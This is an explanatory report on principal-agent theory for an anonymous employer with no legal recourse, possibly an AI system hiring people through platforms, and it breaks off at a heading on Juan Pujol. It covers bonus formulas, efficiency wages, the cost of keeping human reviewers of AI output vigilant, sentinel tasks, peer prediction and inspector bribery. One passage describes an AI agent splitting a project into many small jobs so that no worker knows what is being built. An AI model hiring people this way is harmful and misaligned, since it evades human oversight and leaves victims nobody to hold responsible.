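# Principal-agent problems for an anonymous employer without legal recourse

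## Who is the anonymous employer, and what does it lack?

A principal-agent problem arises when a principal pays an agent to act on its behalf, and the agent has his own interests and knows things about the work that the principal does not. Economists have applied the idea to company managers, tenant farmers, lawyers and suppliers of public services. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström* (2016), the background paper to that year's economics prize, traces the concern to Adam Smith, who doubted that company directors would watch over other people's money as carefully as their own. The formal theory dates largely from the 1970s, when James Mirrlees and Bengt Holmström worked out how an employer should pay workers when it can observe their results but not their effort.

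Most of that theory assumes an employer with a name, a contract and a court to enforce the contract. An anonymous employer has none of these, which makes the problem harder. It may be a person, an organisation or an AI system. It has money to pay for a task, but it cannot sue the people it hires, meet them or make credible threats against them. The case has drawn interest in AI safety because an AI system that can pay people might not need to persuade them. Since "agent" now also means a kind of AI software, this report calls the hired human the worker and the principal the employer.

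### An ordinary hire

Suppose a woman hires a decorator to repaint the window frames of a house she owns in another town. He agrees to strip the old paint, prime the bare wood and put on two top coats. Once the top coats are on, nobody can see whether he primed the wood. If the paint flakes next winter, he may have skipped the primer, or the winter may have been unusually wet.

According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling defined such a relationship in 1976 as a contract under which one party engages another to perform a service and gives them some authority to make decisions. They also listed three costs. The owner pays for monitoring, for example by driving over to check the work. The decorator bears the cost of bonding, which means restricting his own choices, for example by offering a guarantee. The third cost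 is residual loss, the value lost because the decorator still doesn't do quite what the owner would have chosen, despite the monitoring and bonding.

The decorator is tempted to skip the primer because he has to do the work, his employer gets the benefit, and she cannot see what he does. This problem is called moral hazard. Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026) give its standard form in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*. The worker picks one of several actions, which differ in how much effort they take. His choice makes some outcomes more likely than others. The employer sees only the outcome, so she can base his pay only on that. A bad outcome is therefore some evidence of shirking but rarely proof of it.

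Adverse selection happens earlier, before the work begins, when an employer who cannot tell good applicants from bad makes an offer that tends to attract the wrong ones. If the price is mediocre, a careful decorator with plenty of work will ignore it and a careless one will take the job. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) describes the same process in the used-car trade. Buyers who cannot recognise a sound car will not pay extra for one, so the owners of sound cars withdraw from the market.

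Both problems lead to bad work, so they are easy to confuse, but researchers can sometimes measure them separately. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites Edward Lazear's study of a car-glass company that switched from fixed wages to paying per piece. Output per worker rose by 44 percent. About half of the gain came from the average worker responding to the new incentive, and the rest came from more productive people choosing to work there.

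Any offer of pay has to satisfy two conditions. The participation constraint requires that the worker prefer the job to no job. The incentive constraint requires that, once he has the job, he prefer effort to shirking. A flat fee for the windows may meet the participation constraint but fail the incentive constraint, because the decorator earns the same with or without primer. In Dütting and colleagues' model, the worker never owes the employer money and loses nothing by taking the job and doing no work, so he has no reason to turn down any offer, however low.

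Both conditions depend on what the worker believes. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026) defines the incentive constraint by what is best for the worker under his own model of how the world will respond to him, which may differ from the employer's. An employer's intention to pay motivates effort only if the worker believes the employer will pay.

Without courts, the difference between observable and verifiable facts also matters a good deal. Suppose the owner visits in spring, scrapes at a flake and finds bare wood. Economists call what happened observable, because both she and he now know it. It is verifiable only if she could prove it to an outsider such as a judge. The Academy explains that an employer may be unable to see an action, or may see it but have been unable to describe it properly in advance, and that even when the employer can do both, a court may have no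 way to establish what the worker did. Much of Oliver Hart's work starts from these limits. For example, a company that hires a researcher to invent something cannot specify the invention beforehand and may not be able to prove afterwards that it is a poor one.

Nothing is verifiable in the legal sense for an employer that cannot go to court. It must instead convince a third party that controls the money or the worker's future, such as a job platform.

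### The missing tools

A court makes promises binding. The owner can promise the decorator an extra £200 if the paint survives the winter, and he can rely on that because he could sue her for the money. She can advance him money for materials because she could sue to get it back. Few hires end in a lawsuit, but the possibility of one is usually enough to make both sides keep their promises, and without it the contract only records what they intend to do.

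How much the lack of a court matters depends on the job. Paying for performance requires detailed terms beforehand and a way to verify the result afterwards, and many jobs allow neither. The owner could hardly have proved anything about the primer, so a court was never much help with that part of the work. Losing the court matters far more for a parcel with a signed receipt. Where contracts fail, Hart's remedy is ownership, because whoever owns the machine or the finished design can refuse to let others use it, which gives them bargaining power. But an owner whose property is in someone else's hands usually needs a court to get it back, so the anonymous employer loses this remedy too.

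A worker who knows an employer's identity can look into the employer and ask earlier workers whether they were paid. Identity also matters for access to the legal system. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that legal identity is a construct that emerged as trade and cities grew too large for everyone to know each other. In ancient Athens, a man had to be registered as a citizen before he could go to court over a contract. Firms today must register with a state before they can sue or be sued there. An anonymous employer therefore usually has no access to the courts.

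An anonymous employer also can't recommend a worker effectively. Holmström showed that a worker early in his career may work hard without a bonus, because good results raise what later employers will pay him. This incentive depends on later employers hearing about the results and trusting the report, but praise from someone nobody can identify carries little weight.

Meeting in person helps guard against adverse selection. In ten minutes at the house, the owner learns whether the decorator has handled old sash windows before, and the decorator learns whether the owner is likely to quibble over the bill. Having met may also make cheating less comfortable. Contract theory offers little guidance on how much that discomfort matters because, as the Academy acknowledges, its standard models mostly leave out psychology and sociology and treat both sides as rational and selfish.

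On-site supervision directly addresses moral hazard. According to Social Science Space's introduction to Holmström's work, an employer who could monitor perfectly would simply reward the employee who works and punish the one who shirks. A foreman in the garden would see the primer go on. A distant employer has to infer what happened from a photograph, a file or a tracking number, which are better evidence that something was done than of how well it was done. Supervision is never complete, however, and Rauba and colleagues observe that employees find workarounds even where the employer pays for monitoring.

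The last tool is the threat, which is credible if the worker believes that the employer both could and would carry it out. Ordinary employers can threaten dismissal, withheld pay, a bad reference or a claim for damages. Mirrlees showed in 1975 that, in theory, an employer can sometimes come close to the ideal result by setting an enormous penalty for outcomes that would hardly ever occur if the worker did as asked. The Academy remarks that modern legal contracts do not look much like this, and later theorists concentrated on situations where such punishments are infeasible. The anonymous employer is in such a situation because it can take nothing from a worker it cannot reach. It can still hold back money it has not yet paid and work it has not yet offered.

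### The worker cannot sue either

Hadfield and Koh describe the ability to sue and be sued as necessary to make both sides willing to enter a contract. An employer that can't be sued gains some safety, but it has more trouble hiring because workers can see that they would have no remedy.

Either the decorator or the owner, whom he could never trace, has to go first and carry the risk. He may lose a week's wages if he paints before being paid, and he may never turn up if she pays in advance.

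This weakens both conditions on pay. The worker values the promised wage less because he doubts it will arrive, so he may turn down a job he would take from a known firm. The incentive constraint is weakened more when the reward for good work comes at the end, because even a large bonus won't motivate a worker who expects never to receive it. Promising more doesn't help much, since the more the employer owes, the more it would save by disappearing, and a sensible worker will realize this.

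In much online work, courts play no practical part even when the employer is named, because hardly anyone hires a lawyer over a twenty-dollar task, least of all against a client in another country. A named employer still has a known identity, which the anonymous employer lacks.

### Anonymous and pseudonymous employers

A fully anonymous employer leaves nothing to connect one job to the next, so each offer looks to the worker as if it came from someone new. A pseudonymous employer reuses a name, such as a job platform account, a forum handle or a cryptographic key, without revealing who is behind it. The worker still has no one to sue, but he can look up how earlier jobs under that name turned out.

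A record of past behaviour is enough to change the employer's incentives. Hadfield and Koh summarise game theory in which records alone can sustain cooperation, because future partners punish bad behaviour by staying away or offering worse terms. This protection depends on reliable records. Hadfield and Koh cite work by Pei in which parties can manipulate their own histories. Cooperation then always breaks down among long-lived players, though players with somewhat shorter lives can sometimes sustain it. They also suggest that AI systems might trade their records in a market, which would make a record weaker evidence about its current holder.

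A pseudonym is also easier to abandon than a legal name. An employer that has cheated under one account can open another and leave its bad reviews behind. A pseudonym therefore deters cheating only to the extent that building a reputation under a new one would be slow or expensive. A fully anonymous employer has no such reputation to lose, so it must give workers some other reason to trust it.

### Which employers fit the description

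Most AI systems that hire people today do not fit the description of an anonymous employer very well, because a person is behind them. Krook (2026) notes in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that an AI agent can hire through labour platforms such as Fiverr and Upwork only if a user has given it card details or a login. On RentAHuman, a website where AI agents book people for physical errands, Krook finds that users set the tasks and their agents pass them on, although HRD's *AI's latest side hustle* reports that the "employer" there is supposedly software acting on its own instructions rather than a manager or a company. One advertisement that Krook reproduces asked for somebody to hand a cold Pepsi to "my human David" outside a club in Barcelona.

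The law also mostly looks to the person behind an automated system. The Model Law on Automated Contracting (UNCITRAL, 2025), a template for national legislation from the UN's trade-law commission, by default attributes what a system does to the person who uses it, even when the outcome was unexpected. The system itself cannot sue or be sued, and some American legislators want to keep it that way. Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026) lists Idaho, Utah and Washington among the other states where similar measures have passed or are under discussion.

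An AI acting alone, with no person instructing it or answering for it, is therefore the limiting case. It would have no standing in court and could not appear in person, although it might well keep an account with a history, which would make it pseudonymous. A system with a user can come close to this limit if the user hides, which Krook treats separately. It can also seem close to the worker, who sees only a username and a fee, even if a court might eventually trace the account holder. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), a legal commentary, adds that an agent could split one project into hundreds of small jobs for hundreds of strangers, none of whom would know what they were helping to build or whom a victim should pursue.

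Many human employers fit the description at least as well. Sellers on darknet markets need people to pack and post their goods, fraud rings need people to move money through their bank accounts, and intelligence services have recruited strangers over messaging apps for surveillance and sabotage. There are lawful examples too. Businesses and academics who post small tasks on crowdwork sites often appear to the worker as little more than an account name, though the site knows who they are and will usually settle some disputes. These employers do not all lack the same things. A drug importer cannot take a courier to court, but he often knows where the courier lives and can threaten him, which a recruiter working through a messaging app mostly cannot do.

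## What does unobserved effort cost when pay is the only tool?

An employer that cannot supervise, sue or fine the people it hires can still decide how much to pay them and for what. Contract theory provides a way to calculate how much worse off the employer is when pay is its only tool. The simplest case is a single job where the worker trusts the employer to pay and neither side disputes the outcome.

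### One job and one hidden choice

The job is worth $300 to the employer if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. It succeeds with probability 0.8 if the worker makes an effort and 0.4 if he shirks, since careless work sometimes turns out fine. Effort costs him $40 in time and trouble, and shirking costs him nothing. He has no better offer elsewhere. The employer sees only whether the job succeeded, and because it cannot fine him, the least it can pay him is zero.

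A flat fee would buy no effort, so the employer offers a bonus, b, for success and nothing for failure. The worker can expect 0.8b − 40 if he makes the effort and 0.4b if he shirks. Effort becomes worthwhile once the extra 0.4b covers the $40, which happens at b = $100. In general, the smallest bonus that works is

b = c / (pH − pL)

where c is the cost of effort, pH is the chance of success with effort and pL is the chance without it. At exactly $100 the worker is indifferent, and economists usually assume that he then does what the employer wants. One more cent would make sure of it.

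The employer pays the bonus eight times in ten, so the expected pay is $80. Of this, $40 compensates the worker for his effort, and the other $40 is his agency rent, which he earns because the employer cannot see what he does. The employer can't eliminate this rent by bargaining for a lower bonus. With a $90 bonus, the worker would on average come out $32 ahead by working and $36 ahead by shirking, so he would shirk.

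| | Expected value of the job | Expected pay | Employer keeps | Worker keeps after effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible effort, paid at cost | $240 | $40 | $200 | $0 |
| Hidden effort, $100 bonus | $240 | $80 | $160 | $40 |
| Hidden effort, no bonus | $120 | $0 | $120 | $0 |

The rent comes from hidden effort and limited liability together. If the employer could fine the worker, it could pay him $60 for success and charge him $40 for failure. The gap between the two outcomes would still be $100, so he would still make the effort, but his expected pay would fall to $40 and the rent would disappear. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes another solution, selling the project to a worker who has savings and does not mind risk. He would pay $200 in advance and keep the whole $300 if the job succeeded. Few people would hand $200 to an employer they could not identify, and many who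 do small jobs for strangers do not have $200 to spare.

In this example the rent only moves money from the employer to the worker, because the effort still happens. The loss is more serious for less valuable jobs. Effort raises the chance of success by 0.4, so it is worth its $40 cost whenever success is worth more than $100. But the employer has to spend $80 to get it, so it will offer the bonus only if success is worth more than $200. If success is worth between $100 and $200, the employer settles for careless work even though careful work would be worth more than its cost.

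### Risk

The $100 bonus is also risky for the worker. A worker who does everything properly still goes unpaid one time in five, which matters to someone who lives on such payments. The Academy's standard model accounts for this risk by subtracting half the worker's risk aversion times the variance of his pay from his expected pay.

That penalty leads to a well-known formula for how much of the result a worker should receive. Output equals effort plus luck, and luck has variance σ². Effort of size a costs the worker ½ca², where c now measures how steeply the cost of effort rises (it is no longer the $40 above). He receives a fixed sum plus a share of output. He will increase his effort until the cost of a little more equals his share of what it produces, so a = share/c. The employer must also compensate him for the risk, which costs ½ρ × share² × σ², where ρ is his risk aversion. If the employer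 adjusts the fixed sum so that he only just accepts, it ends up bearing both costs. It therefore chooses the share that maximises output minus both costs:

share = 1 / (1 + ρcσ²)

If luck doesn't affect output or the worker isn't risk-averse, the best share is 1 and he keeps every extra dollar he produces, as in the sale of the project. If ρ and c are both 0.01 and luck typically moves output by $100 in either direction, the best share is one half. If luck typically moves output by $200, the best share falls to one fifth, and the worker's effort falls in the same proportion.

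This formula allows the worker's total pay to go negative after bad luck, so the exact share does not apply when the employer cannot fine the worker. But it still costs more to base pay on performance when the measure of performance is noisier. An employer can average out much of the luck by giving the same person a hundred jobs, but not by hiring a hundred strangers once each.

### Finding better evidence of effort

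The employer can also look for evidence beyond the result. In 1979, Holmström worked out when such evidence should affect pay, a rule economists call the informativeness principle. As the Academy states it, pay should depend on an extra signal if, and only if, the signal adds information about the worker's action beyond what the result reveals.

A signal is useful in setting pay if it gives evidence of the worker's effort or luck. For a house painter, a time-stamped photograph of primer on bare wood is evidence of effort, while a weather report helps the owner decide whether to blame the painter or the rain for flaking paint. A signal unrelated to effort or luck would only add risk to the worker's pay.

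The gain from an extra signal of effort can be large. Suppose the employer in the base example also receives a signal that appears 90 percent of the time after effort and 30 percent of the time after shirking, independently of whether the job succeeds. The employer now pays only if the signal appears and the job succeeds. A worker who makes the effort meets that standard with probability 0.72, and one who shirks meets it with probability 0.12. The bonus falls to $66.67, expected pay falls to $48, and the rent falls from $40 to $8.

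The rent equals what a shirker could expect to collect, pL × b, which can be rewritten as c / (pH/pL − 1). It therefore depends on the ratio of an honest worker's chance of being paid to a shirker's. That ratio was 2 in the original example and is 6 with the signal. But a signal loses this value if a shirker can fake it, and he has a reason to fake it as soon as his pay depends on it.

Employers do not always follow the principle, even when the information is free. VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* gives the example of oil executives, whose bonuses often rise with the oil price even though a higher price benefits every oil company. The article cites research by Bertrand and Mullainathan, who attribute this to weak governance in firms with many scattered shareholders.

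### Work that nobody measures

Paying for results works well when they are easy to count. The Academy cites Shearer's field experiment at a tree-planting firm, where productivity rose by more than 20 percent when planters moved from fixed wages to piece rates. Most jobs, however, include some work that is harder to count.

As VoxEU explains, Holmström and Paul Milgrom pointed out in 1991 that a contract both divides risk between the two sides and shifts the worker's incentives from one task to another. Economists call this the multitasking problem.

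An employer might ask someone to photograph every shop on a street and find out from each owner when the shop opens. The employer can count the photographs but can't easily check the opening hours. A photograph takes two minutes and a conversation takes three. At $1 per photograph, a worker who does the whole job earns $12 an hour, while one who takes the photographs and makes up the opening hours earns $30. Doubling the rate would widen the gap from $18 an hour to $36. The employer would get the photographs faster than with no piece rate, but the opening hours would be less accurate.

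The two tasks compete for the same hours, so rewarding one in effect penalizes the other. The best response may be to weaken the reward. A worker on a flat fee gains nothing by favouring the photographs, and if he takes some pride in his work or doesn't mind talking to shopkeepers, he may do both tasks reasonably well. This is one explanation for why so many ordinary jobs come with a salary and no bonus.

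Weak incentives suit an anonymous employer less well. A salaried employee usually has a supervisor, colleagues and a career to keep him working when his pay does not depend on results, while a stranger on a flat fee has only his own conscientiousness. The employer can instead split the job, paying one worker per photograph and making another responsible for the opening hours, but it still needs some way to check the second worker's answers. Or it can offer only jobs where it can measure nearly everything it wants, which rules out much of the work that requires judgement.

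### The threat of dismissal

Ordinary employers can often get staff to work without bonuses because staff do not want to lose a good job. In *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984) worked out how good the job has to be to prevent shirking.

In their model, a worker earns a wage w each period, and his effort costs him e. If he shirks, the employer catches him at rate q and fires him. The job also ends for unrelated reasons at rate s. An unemployed worker receives income z and finds a new job at rate a. Everyone discounts the future at interest rate r.

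A worker who shirks saves e now but risks losing his job. The chance of being caught multiplied by the value of keeping the job must therefore be at least e, which means that having the job must be worth at least e/q more to him than being out of work. Acemoglu (2024), in *Efficiency Wages*, a set of MIT lecture notes, gives the value of having the job as (w − e − z) / (r + s + a). The worker's gain in each period is w − e − z, and dividing by the three rates allows for the fact that he discounts later gains, might lose the job anyway and would eventually find another. Putting the two together gives the no-shirking wage:

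w ≥ z + e + (e/q)(r + s + a)

The first two terms are the pay needed to attract the worker, and the last is the premium needed to keep him honest. Economists call a wage that includes such a premium an efficiency wage.

The wage needed to prevent shirking rises sharply if the job is short or easy to replace. Suppose effort costs the worker $40 a day and the employer takes ten days on average to catch a shirker. The job lasts 50 days on average, and a worker who loses it needs 20 days to find another. Ignoring interest and income while out of work, the wage has to be $68 a day. If the worker could find an equally good job within a day, it would have to be $448. If instead the job lasted only about a day, it would have to be $460.

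At those wages the employer would do better to try something else. Shapiro and Stiglitz show that if a dismissed worker can get an equivalent job immediately, no wage is high enough to deter shirking, because he loses nothing by being fired. They conclude that some unemployment is unavoidable in a market where employers rely on dismissal for discipline. In practice the threat can work without unemployment, as long as the fired worker's next job is worse.

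Dismissal is a weak threat in one-off online jobs. The job is short, so the worker has little future pay to lose. He may find a similar task from another client the same afternoon, or use a new account to return to the employer that rejected him.

Shapiro and Stiglitz assumed that all workers are identical, so the next employer learns nothing from a firing and attaches no stigma to it. They called this their strongest assumption and accepted that stigma could discipline workers even at full employment. The assumption is nearly true for someone who can freely change his name. Being fired matters more if he has spent a year building good ratings under the old name, since he would have to start again. Shapiro and Stiglitz note that moving expenses and skills useful only in one firm similarly leave a worker worse off if he loses his job. They also considered requiring workers to post a bond,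 but warned that the employer could keep it by falsely accusing them of shirking.

### When shirking nearly always passes

Without a lasting relationship, the employer must go back to paying for each result. The bonus then depends on how strongly the worker's effort affects the chance of being paid. Effort may affect that chance much less than it affects the quality of the job.

Suppose that shirked work, like the unprimed window frames, passes the employer's inspection 98 percent of the time and honest work passes 99 percent of the time. Effort raises the worker's chance of being paid by one percentage point, so the bonus formula gives $40 / 0.01, or $4,000. Expected pay is $3,960, of which $3,920 is rent. The effort still costs only $40 and adds $120 to the job's expected value, but the employer would be foolish to pay that much for it, so it will pay a small fee and accept careless work.

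Better inspection would help far more than a bigger budget. If shirked work failed half the time while honest work still passed 99 percent of the time, a bonus of about $82 would be enough.

Sometimes effort makes little difference to the outcome, even when the inspection is accurate. If effort raises the chance of success from 98 to 99 percent, it is worth its $40 cost when success is worth at least $4,000. But an employer that can pay only for success will not find it worthwhile to induce that effort unless success is worth at least $396,000. This makes it especially hard to hire someone to guard against rare disasters, because usually nothing happens even if the guard sleeps through his shift.

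### Workers with an accurate AI assistant

AI tools create the same difficulty in routine work. When a person is supposed to check an answer drafted by an AI system, their effort matters only if the draft is wrong, which happens less often as the AI gets better.

According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon found that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable. They called this the human-AI contracting paradox in 2025. An organisation may therefore sensibly delay adopting a better system, drop the human check and accept occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable system that keeps its staff alert. The article recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people know where to look for errors.

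There is some evidence that real workers behave this way. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* reports an experiment in which 181 professional recruiters reviewed 44 résumés, some with the help of AI recommendations whose quality was varied at random. Recruiters with the better AI judged the applications less accurately than those with the worse one. This supports the idea that people are less attentive when the AI is good, though the experiment did not measure how much extra pay would have restored their attention.

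*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) gives a more general version of the theory. In its model, the employer supplies an AI assistant that makes an error with probability p. The worker knows p and the pay rules, and decides how carefully to check. More effort gives him a better chance of catching an error, and any error he misses goes into the final answer. The employer cannot see his effort and pays according to the accuracy of the answers.

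In the base example, if effort catches every error, a worker who makes the effort is always right, while one who submits the AI's draft unread is right with probability 1 − p. The smallest bonus that makes the effort worthwhile is therefore $40/p. That is $100 if the AI is wrong 40 percent of the time, $4,000 if it is wrong 1 percent of the time and $40,000 if it is wrong once in a thousand. Yin and colleagues prove that if pay rises linearly with accuracy and the worker is risk-neutral, expected pay must grow at least in proportion to 1/p. They call this incentive collapse.

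A weaker result also holds for more complicated payment rules, including random spot checks and bonuses for overall accuracy. Expected pay still has to grow without limit as errors become rarer, but for a risk-neutral worker the proven minimum grows only with the logarithm of 1/p, which is much slower.

The proof of this second result requires a single payment rule that keeps the worker honest at every error rate. An employer that knows the error rate and buys work in large batches can do better until errors become too rare. If the AI is wrong 1 percent of the time, the employer can hide 300 items with known answers in the batch and pay only if all 300 are right. A worker who checks nothing then has about a 5 percent chance of being paid, so a bonus slightly above the cost of checking is enough. But if the AI improves to one error in a thousand, the employer needs 3,000 known answers for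 the same protection.

Yin and colleagues propose planting errors, which they call sentinel tasks. The employer picks a small fraction of items at random, replaces the AI's answer with a wrong one, and pays a bonus if the worker corrects it. In the base example, if one draft in ten contains a planted error that any worker who checks will find, a $400 bonus for correcting it gives an honest worker an expected $40 per draft, which just covers his effort. A worker who checks nothing never earns the bonus, so the employer pays no rent, and the AI's own error rate no longer affects the calculation. However, the employer wastes one job in ten on a question it could already answer.

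The method depends on the worker being unable to recognise the planted errors. Yin and colleagues think real mistakes from the AI's past work are the safest choice, because they look like any other mistake it might make. Invented errors are easier to produce in bulk but easier to spot. A worker with only a rough idea of which items are planted will still make some effort on the others, but one who can always tell before he starts will check only the planted items.

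In tests, the method cut the budget needed for equally precise estimates by roughly 80 percent on a survey about the 2020 American election and 70 percent on protein data. The workers were simulated, however, and either behaved as the model assumed or responded more weakly to pay. The results show that the method works if people respond to incentives in roughly this way, but they are not evidence that real people do.

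An anonymous employer would have two further problems if it planted errors in an AI assistant's output and paid a large bonus for catching them. The worker has to believe that the employer will pay on the rare occasions when he earns the bonus, even though it could deny having planted anything. The employer also has to control the assistant, but a freelancer working at home may be using his own chatbot. Yin and colleagues suggest that an employer in this position add tasks that AI is known to get wrong, although this makes the mix of tasks less representative.

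A worker's own AI tools can raise the bonus needed to get careful work, even without changing the chance of success. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, assume that AI makes passable work much easier and excellent work only slightly easier, and cite several studies of AI at work in support. The bonus depends on the difference in cost between the two. Suppose careless work on the $300 job used to cost the worker $20 and careful work $60. The difference is $40, so the bonus is $100 as before. If AI cuts these costs to $2 and $54, the difference grows to $52 and the bonus to $130. The employer's profit from careful work then falls from $160 to $136, even though both kinds of work have become easier.

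The employer's profit from careless work has meanwhile risen from $100 to $118, because it can attract a worker for less. If the change were large enough, the employer would stop paying for careful work altogether. Fahn and colleagues find that this can happen even when careful work would create more value in total, and that it can leave both employer and worker worse off. They also find that workers who can adopt AI without the employer's agreement will do so even when both sides lose.

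## How can the employer tell whom it has hired and whether the work was done?

The bonus calculations so far depend on the worker being able to do the job and the employer being able to recognise a success. An employer that hires strangers online can't rely on either.

### Who answers the offer

An anonymous employer's offer puts off people with good alternatives, since they have the least reason to risk going unpaid. Those who reply include honest workers who are short of money, people who hope to be paid for nothing, and people who want the job for reasons of their own.

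When German military intelligence, the Abwehr, recruited spies to send to Britain in the Second World War, the job came with passage there, which appealed most to people who already wanted to go. *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945* (Masterman, 1972) describes several such recruits. Masterman wrote it as an official report in 1945, after helping to run Britain's double agents. One recruit, codenamed Lipstick, was a Catalan separatist who wanted to meet other Catalans in England and needed travel papers. The Germans gave him secret ink and taught him to use it, while he kept the British embassy in Madrid informed. Another, a safe-blower codenamed Zigzag, said he had volunteered only to escape to Britain, and he gave himself up as soon as he landed.

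Raising the fee does not keep impostors out. Suppose a careful worker's effort costs him $40 and he could make a $30 profit elsewhere, so he ignores any offer below $70. An impostor spends $5 faking a result and has an even chance of being paid for it, so he applies for any job paying more than $10, including every job that attracts the careful worker. If the employer raises its fee from $60 to $80, the careful worker applies, but the impostor's expected profit also rises, from $25 to $35. The impostor can also apply for twenty jobs in the time an honest worker needs for one, so a higher fee may bring in more fakes than good work.

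### Trial tasks

An employer can screen strangers by giving them small trial jobs first. Suppose half the applicants are competent and succeed at 80 percent of jobs, and the other half succeed at 40 percent. About 89 percent of those who succeed at three trial jobs in a row are competent.

Trials are much worse at detecting a competent cheat, who works carefully while the sums are small and stops when the employer trusts him with something worth stealing. If the trials are paid, the cheat earns a wage while he waits. If they are unpaid and each takes $40 worth of effort, three will deter anyone who hopes to steal less than $120. But honest applicants must do the same unpaid work, with no assurance that the anonymous employer has a real job to offer.

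The employer can instead limit how much it risks at once by dividing a large job into pieces worth no more than the trial. This works for a job involving a thousand photographs, but not for delivering one valuable parcel, because that job can't be divided.

### When failure can pass for success

In the base example, effort raised the chance of success on a $300 job from 0.4 to 0.8, and a $100 bonus was enough to compensate the worker for it. If the worker reports the result himself, he may be able to pass off some failures as successes. Suppose he can do this with half of them. A worker who makes the effort fails on average in two jobs out of ten and hides one of those failures, so he gets the bonus 90 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for a worker who shirks.

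Working rather than shirking now raises the worker's chance of earning the bonus by only 0.2, down from 0.4, so the bonus has to double to $200. Expected pay is then $180. The job is still worth only $240 on average, because disguising a failure adds no value. The employer therefore keeps $60, but would keep $120 by offering no bonus and accepting careless work.

| Failures that pass as successes | Chance of pay with effort | Chance of pay when shirking | Bonus needed | Expected pay | Employer keeps |
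|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 40% | $100 | $80 | $160 |
| A quarter | 85% | 55% | $133 | $113 | $127 |
| Half | 90% | 70% | $200 | $180 | $60 |

Effort stops being worth paying for once more than two in seven failures pass as successes. Faking also makes it harder to attract better workers. With a $100 bonus and honest reporting, someone who succeeds 80 percent of the time expects to earn $80, twice as much as someone who succeeds 40 percent of the time. If half of all failures pass as successes, the better worker expects $90 and the worse one $70.

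These figures leave out the cost of faking. If a fake takes $60 worth of trouble and works half the time, nobody will attempt it for a $100 bonus, because it would bring in only $50 on average. The original contract then still works. If the trouble falls to $5, everyone who fails at the task has a reason to fake it. Raising the bonus to restore effort on the real work then also makes faking more profitable. A useful check has to make a fake cost more than it earns on average.

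### Photographs and test questions

Photographs are cheap to ask for but, like any signal of effort, they are worth little if a shirker can fake them.

The employer can make forgery harder by asking for something the worker could not have prepared. It might send him a code word to chalk on the doorstep within a minute, or tell him during a live video call where to point the camera. Such requests rule out old photographs and pictures from the web, but they give less protection against software that can alter an image on demand. Location data is also weak evidence because the worker controls the phone it comes from, and can make it report a false position or lend it to a friend. A delivery firm's scan of a parcel is better evidence because the worker would have to deceive or bribe somebody else to fake it.

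For information work, the employer can include questions whose answers it already knows, as it could when people were checking AI drafts. This catches workers who invent every answer much more reliably than those who invent a few. If the employer wants the opening hours of fifty shops and already knows the hours of five, a worker who invents all fifty answers, and whose guesses are right one time in five, has about a 3 in 10,000 chance of getting all five known shops right. A worker who invents only five answers and asks the other shops has a 58 percent chance of not inventing an answer for any of the known shops.

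As with planted errors, the worker must not be able to recognise the test questions. In 1942, a captured German document showed the British what German intelligence already knew about their army, and the Germans' questions to agents seemed designed to fill the gaps. Masterman explains that the British could therefore tell where they could safely lie.

### Duplicate workers and peer prediction

An employer that knows none of the answers can assign the same shops to two workers and compare their reports. This doubles the cost, or raises it by a tenth if the employer duplicates only every tenth shop. Two workers who invent opening hours separately will rarely give the same ones, but their reports will match if both copy the hours from the same website or if one person holds both accounts.

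Peer prediction is a more careful way of paying for agreement. According to *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (2024), Miller and colleagues proposed it in 2005 for information that nobody can verify. They suggested rewarding a report by how well it predicts another worker's report.

If the employer pays simply for matching answers, workers can earn more by always giving the same answer than by doing the work. Suppose two workers have to find out whether each shop opens before nine. Half the shops do, and a worker who goes to look is right 90 percent of the time. Two honest workers will agree on 82 percent of the shops, but two who stay at home and answer "yes" every time will agree on all of them. The employer can correct for this by subtracting the rate at which one worker's answer about a shop matches the other's answer about a different shop. Honest workers then score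 82 − 50 = 32, and the pair who always answer "yes" score 100 − 100 = 0.

Two workers who consult the same chatbot can still outscore the honest pair. If it gives both of them the same answers, half of them "yes", they score 100 − 50 = 50. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) proposes scoring human answers after accounting for what an outside source, such as a language model, would have answered. In the shop example, the employer could put the same questions to the chatbot, then compare the workers' answers about different shops only where the chatbot gave the same answer for those shops. Workers who copied the chatbot would score zero. If the chatbot answers correctly for 80 percent of the shops, two honest workers would still score about 20.

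To do this, the employer needs a model whose answers resemble those the workers copied, and workers who do not talk to each other. Two workers who talk could agree to answer "yes" whenever a shop's name has an even number of letters, and would earn about 50 without visiting any shop.

### Inspectors and the people who inspect them

For much physical work the employer has to pay someone to go and look. In *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972), Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz argued that when people work as a team and nobody can easily measure what each contributes, it makes sense for one person to specialise in monitoring the others. The monitor might also slack, so they proposed letting him keep whatever is left after everyone else has been paid, which means he loses money if he does.

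An anonymous employer could pay a local contractor for a successful result and let him hire and supervise the workers. The employer would no longer have to watch each worker, but it would still have to find out whether the job had succeeded, and the contractor would have a reason to fake success.

Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) analyses bribery of the inspector. If a bad report would cost the worker a $100 bonus, he will pay up to $100 to suppress it. An employer that wants the truth must therefore make a bad report worth at least $100 to the inspector, unless the worker and inspector would find a secret deal hard to arrange. In Tirole's model the inspector can hide evidence but cannot invent it. An inspector who can invent it has a reason to frame honest workers for the reward, or to extort money from them by threatening to.

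An employer that cannot check identities also risks hiring the worker, under another name, to inspect and approve his own work. Choosing inspectors at random from another platform reduces this risk, as does sending two who do not know about each other. But two visits at $40 each would use up half of the $160 the employer hoped to keep in the base example.

### Juan Pujol's invented network

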